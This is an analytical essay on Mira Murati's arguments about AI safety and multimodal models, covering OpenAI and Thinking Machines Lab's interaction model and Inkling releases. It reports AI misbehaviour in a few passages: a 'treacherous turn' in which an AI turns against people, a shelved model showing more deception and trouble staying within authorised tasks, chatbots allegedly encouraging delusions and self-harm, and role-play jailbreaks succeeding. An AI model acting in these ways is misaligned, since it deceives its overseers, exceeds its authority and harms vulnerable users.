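When Swisher asked about the coming election, Murati said existing systems were already "very capable of persuasion". She feared that somebody could use them to steer a whole society, which she called "incredibly scary". This was one of her most serious warnings, and it had little to do with images or sound. A realistic voice or video might make persuasion more effective, but a chatbot can also argue with millions of people in text.

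Her remark to Robison and Lev-Ram about a "small chance" that AI could end civilisation was also about AI in general. In the same interview she distinguished ordinary misuse from a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system that had seemed cooperative turns against people. She wanted regulation for the latter, and compared its stakes to those of nuclear weapons.

She told Swisher that the biggest risk was misunderstanding what AI can do and how it could go wrong. She also used this risk to argue for releasing AI, saying that OpenAI had made GPT-4o free partly so that everyone could get a sense of the new modalities and their limits. People who use a voice assistant every day do learn how it sounds and when it makes things up, but they learn very little about rare or hidden behaviour, such as the treacherous turn she had warned about.

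### Whether a smarter system is easier to direct

At Dartmouth in June 2024, Murati argued that progress in AI would itself help with safety. She said capability and safety "go hand-in-hand" because it is easier to direct a smarter system by telling it not to do certain things (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She had made a similar point to the Associated Press in 2023. Both arguments have the same gap, since a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

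The argument also doesn't cover a user who wants to do harm. Murati gave Swisher the example of a request for shoplifting tips. A model that OpenAI has instructed to be helpful and respect the law might answer with advice on preventing shoplifting, which a thief could also use. Her decisions about voice and video are stronger evidence against the slogan. OpenAI withheld its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, because it imitated voices so well, and a worse version would have been safer to release.

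Jan Leike had just made a different criticism of OpenAI, writing when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Ilya Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much more capable than people. Murati told Swisher that she disagreed with Leike. She said his team was only one of many working on safety, pointed to OpenAI's record of releases, and suggested that critics wrongly treat safety and capability as separate and competing.

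This reply didn't address his complaint about how the company divided its attention and resources. Murati had told Robison and Lev-Ram in 2023 that OpenAI had "a whole team" and "a ton of compute power" for superalignment. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Even if capability and safety research help each other, a company still has to decide how much of its resources to give each.

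A later OpenAI model gives some evidence on whether smarter systems are easier to direct. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such trouble with authorised tasks in a model near the frontier is a direct counterexample to the simple version of Murati's argument.

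A weaker version of the claim still holds. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the problem did not stop it from building advanced models that met its standards. But greater capability was not enough to make a model obedient, since GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass.

### The warning about addiction and what followed

In September 2023, the month OpenAI announced ChatGPT's voice feature, Murati warned at the Atlantic Festival in Washington that developers might design AI systems badly, so that "they become extremely addictive and we sort of become enslaved to them". TheBlaze's *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people* took the quotation from the Epoch Times. In the quoted remarks, she was talking about more capable AI in general and did not mention voice.

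In an early hint of voice's appeal, OpenAI's head of safety posted a few days after the feature's release that she "felt heard & warm" after an emotional conversation with it about stress and work-life balance. She suggested that others try it, as RealClearBooks' *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us* (2024) recounts. Murati was more reserved about such relationships. In a Bloomberg interview from her time at OpenAI, later reposted as *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), she said developers should be very careful about putting powerful systems in front of "more vulnerable populations", including children. Asked if she could imagine having a relationship with an AI, she said yes, "as a reliable tool".

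The *GPT-4o System Card* treated emotional reliance on the model as a risk that its humanlike voice could increase. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond, such as telling the model that this was their last day together. OpenAI said it needed to study the effects over longer periods.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some wrote as though they had lost a friend. The company restored the old model for paying users within days. Much of what they missed was its warm, encouraging manner in typed conversation. Paoli (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* that by November, chatbots were under scrutiny because people were forming relationships with them or relying on them for therapy.

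In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Since participants chose how long to talk, lonely people may have talked more. The results still give little support to the idea that a humanlike voice is the main cause of dependence.

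The most serious allegations don't depend on voice or video either. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A chatbot could do everything the states describe using only text, whereas the Biden robocalls required a synthetic voice and the King videos a video generator.

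## 2025 to 2026: multimodal models built for working with people

At Thinking Machines Lab, her own company, Murati's case for multimodal AI shifted from what a model understands to how people work with it. In its unsigned founding text, the company called multimodality "critical to enabling more natural and efficient communication". It expected the extra modalities to preserve more information, capture people's intent better and help AI fit into real-world settings. Of these goals, only fitting into real-world settings might require the "robust concept of the world" that Murati had described in 2023. The company listed intelligence as a separate priority and gave science and programming as examples.

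Murati had already made part of this case to Robison and Lev-Ram in 2023, but the founding text doesn't link multimodality to AGI as she did then.

### Why a wider channel might keep people involved

Murati explained the new emphasis to Bloomberg's Emily Chang on 4 June 2026, in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*. She said that today's models take turns with the user and that while they think, "it's almost like they're deaf and blind". People, she added, learn a lot from each other's silences and interruptions. She wanted a "high bandwidth interaction" that would keep people involved as AI advances.

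Thinking Machines Lab made the argument at more length in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an unsigned essay from mid-2026. A chef working on a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses knowledge that nobody has written down and that changes with each day's work. To share it with an AI, they have "a small text box and a long wait". If the AI could watch, listen and accept interruptions, they could correct it while it worked.

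This works better for the chef than for the shopkeeper, because the right thickness of a sauce is easier to show a camera than to describe, while a shopkeeper can type "the regulars come in on Thursdays" in a few seconds. A better interface also can't make anyone use it. An employer who wants to run a kitchen without a chef will not keep one just because the AI has become better at understanding chefs.

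Murati told Chang that advanced AI could be among the best "tools for thought" people have ever had. She compared it to modern numerals, which let a child do multiplication that would be miserable in Roman ones. Modern numerals helped because they were a better notation, not because they carried more data per second. By the same reasoning, a well-chosen diagram might help someone's thinking more than an hour of live video. Thinking Machines Lab seems to see this too, since *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) invites work on models that explain complex results in visual formats.

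Chang also asked whether people should trust the current leaders of AI, including Sam Altman. Murati replied that governance "should not hinge on one person" and needs checks and balances, because even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of their decisions. She had seen this in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and made her interim chief executive. She told Chang that the company would quite likely have imploded if she had not acted. Interaction models don't provide these checks, because a user who can interrupt a model still has no say in how its developer trains it. To address this, Murati wanted labs to share their knowledge and tools, and she gave this as part of the reason for her company's more open approach.

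### Five exchanges a second

Thinking Machines Lab announced its first interaction model, TML-Interaction-Small, in May 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts of which only a few process each token, so it uses only 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters at a time. It processes a conversation in slices of 200 milliseconds.

1. The user's device sends the latest 200 milliseconds of sound and video to a server.
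2. Light input layers, trained together with the transformer, convert the slice into vectors. The server adds them to a record of the session that it keeps in memory, so it doesn't have to reload the conversation five times a second.
3. The transformer produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech, text or silence.
4. The next slice arrives, including anything the user did while the model was speaking.

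The network itself determines when the user has finished, without a separate program. It does this as part of producing its output, so it can take into account an unfinished sentence as well as a pause.

Suppose someone asks the model to count push-ups and then does eight in ten seconds without speaking. Those ten seconds contain 50 slices of 0.2 seconds each. In each slice, the model receives new visual input and can speak or stay quiet, so it can say "three" as the third push-up ends. A system that waits for speech might answer "Sure thing!", as in the company's example, and then stay silent because it never hears another cue.

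A fifth of a second is too short for long reasoning, so the interaction model passes hard questions to a slower background model, which can also search the web and use other tools. The interaction model sends the whole conversation along with the question, keeps talking to the user, and brings in the results at a suitable moment.

The company acknowledges that smaller speech models, including Moshi and PersonaPlex, could already listen and speak at the same time without a turn detector. Its own model added video and was also designed to do well on tests of intelligence.

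### Test results on timing and on video

The company compared its model with voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the table, "minimal" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) | GPT-realtime-2.0 (xhigh) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | Qwen 3.5 Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-bench v1: seconds before responding | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 2.14 |
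| FD-bench v1.5: handling interruptions and other speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 39.0 |
| QIVD: questions about a video (%) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| Audio MultiChallenge: intelligence and instruction-following in speech (%) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 | – |

The strongest result is on FD-bench v1.5, which tests models with recordings of users interrupting, murmuring agreement or talking to somebody else, and of other people talking in the background. The model responded much faster than GPT-realtime-2.0, but less than two tenths of a second faster than Gemini.

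Unlike a recording, a person can react to the model, and might stop, repeat the sentence or give up if it talks over them. The company did not report whether people finished real tasks faster or with fewer misunderstandings, which would be the best evidence for the communication claim.

The company also tested abilities that existing benchmarks did not measure. In one test, the model had to speak at set times, such as reminding someone to breathe in and out every four seconds. In another, it had to count repeated actions in a video, and it passed if its final count was within one of the correct number. The company found that no existing model could meaningfully perform its visual tests. It chose or adapted these tests to show off what its model was built for, so the results establish that the abilities are new but not how useful they are.

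The results provide much less support for the claim about understanding, because deciding when to speak is a different skill from knowing how the world works. In QIVD, a person performs an action on camera and asks a question aloud, so the model has to work out what the video shows. The interaction model takes in video continuously, but it scored lower than every other system in the comparison except the older GPT-realtime-1.5. This doesn't refute the claim, because the systems also differ in size and training.

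Longer reasoning made a bigger difference than the live design. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning with spoken questions, the interaction model scored 75.7% on its own and 96.5% with the background model. GPT-realtime-2.0 also scored much higher on Audio MultiChallenge when it reasoned for longer, and overtook the interaction model.

All seven systems in the company's comparison followed written instructions better than spoken ones, which fits poorly with the communication claim. TML-Interaction-Small scored 89.7% on written instructions and 82.1% on spoken ones. The two tests may differ in more than modality, but a user who cares most about getting exactly what they asked for might do better to type.

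### Long sessions, bad connections and spoken refusals

An hour of conversation contains 18,000 slices of 200 milliseconds each, and the accumulated sound and video soon become hard for the model to manage. A poor internet connection makes the experience much worse. The company's larger models are too slow for such short slices, so for now people can't talk directly to its most capable models in this way.

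The company used synthetic speech to train the model to refuse harmful requests in natural spoken language without refusing harmless ones. It also used an automated red-teaming system to generate long conversations for the same purpose. The model refused 99.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, but that test used text, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles such requests in speech or video.

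A week after the announcement, Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of $100,000 for outside research, including on safety in live multimodal systems. It asked how a system could detect dangerous requests and behaviour across modalities and "respond in time". A live model may already be talking when the user gets to the dangerous part of a request, whereas a typed chatbot can check the whole request and its own whole answer before the user sees anything.

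The company planned a limited preview in the months after May and a wider release by the end of 2026. There was no sign of the wider release by early December. The list of models on its website included one from November by then, but the word "Interaction" in that list still linked to the May announcement.

### Inkling and the release of model weights

Thinking Machines Lab did release a different kind of multimodal model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling*, 2026). It was the company's first open-weight model. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The company wrote that "Inkling is not the strongest overall model available today" and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt with Tinker. According to its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Inkling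 accepts text, images and sound but answers only in text.

Inkling trained on a lot besides text, so its scores on text questions offer a limited test of the understanding claim. On the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, the card lists 29.7% for Inkling, 40.1% for GLM 5.2, 35.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 26.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It has no vision or audio scores for the other three models. Inkling's broader training gave it no obvious advantage in reasoning over text, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about the effect of that training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reported a higher score than Inkling's, 31.6%, for a related model about a quarter of the size.

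Outsiders can't tell much about Inkling's training data. The card lists public, third-party and synthetic data. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the accompanying document on training data very short, with "almost nothing of interest in it". Murati was similarly vague about Sora's training data in 2024.

Open weights also limit iterative deployment. At OpenAI, Murati could tighten a rule after release, but a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) therefore proposes widening access in stages, for instance by first letting people use or adapt a model on monitored servers. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

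Before releasing Inkling, the company considered whether the model's multimodality could make harmful abilities easier to use. It tested the model with harmful prompts and similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The harmless prompts served the same purpose as OpenAI's audits of DALL-E 3. Four outside organisations did further testing, and one, Handshake AI, looked at conversations with vulnerable users about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The tests described on Hugging Face also covered emotional dependency, a risk close to the addiction Murati had warned about in 2023. In those tests, Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests presented as role-play.

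The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. This standard can let the accepted level of risk rise gradually, because each model released under it becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The company put the staged approach into practice with its next model. It released the 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small through Tinker on 5 November with closed weights, and planned to open them the following week, after outside safety tests (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). On 20 November, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced a much smaller model that accepts text and images.

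The announcement of Inkling 2 Small stressed its gains "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". The model uses vision to look at the websites, games and 3D designs it has made and improve them. Vision here lets the model work without a person's feedback, whereas the founding text presented multimodality as a way to involve people.

### Copying, autonomy and privacy

Rivals can build the same kind of interface. According to gentic.news, OpenBMB and Tsinghua University published an open project based on the same idea on 16 May, five days after Thinking Machines Lab announced its interaction model. That is too soon for a copy, so other researchers were probably already working on the idea. OpenAI's GPT-Live models, which also listen and speak at once, were in ChatGPT by October. Thinking Machines Lab has made imitation easier by describing its design and contributing code for streaming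 sessions to SGLang, a free program for running models.

Murati told Chang that having several companies with different approaches is good for the world, and that there is plenty of room for something distinctive. The company's business also relies on customers adapting models to their own work, which a copied voice interface wouldn't replace. But copying is mainly a commercial problem. If other companies adopt live multimodal conversation because their users like it, that supports the communication claim.

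A more serious objection is that autonomous agents may not need much conversation. In its May announcement, the company quoted another developer's finding that users saw less benefit from a model when they worked with it directly, partly because it was slow. The model did better at coding when it worked alone for long periods. The company blames the interface, but the finding could equally mean that people prefer to hand over a programming task and come back when it's finished.

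In its essay, Thinking Machines Lab accepts that AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is easy to state and no relevant knowledge is hidden, but argues that most other work is different. Its example is Toyota's 2014 decision to bring expert craftsmen back to automated production lines to keep developing their skills.

The example supports keeping skilled people, but not necessarily talking to machines all day. An agent can learn much of a shop's hidden knowledge from its sales records and send the owner a typed question about the rest. Live conversation should help most when people find out what they want by reacting to attempts, as they often do in design. Nobody knows how much work is like that. Murati conceded to Chang that the autonomous path is "quite a fast way" to advance AI, and her company admits that a lab alone can't measure what people and AI achieve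 together.

The May announcement does not discuss privacy. An interaction model has to receive sound and video even when nobody is talking to it, for example to count someone's push-ups. It also has to process a background conversation in order to ignore it, and the people talking may not know that it is listening. The user's device sends the slices to a server. An organisation with the model's weights could keep the slices on its own machines, but the company has announced no plan to release the weights.
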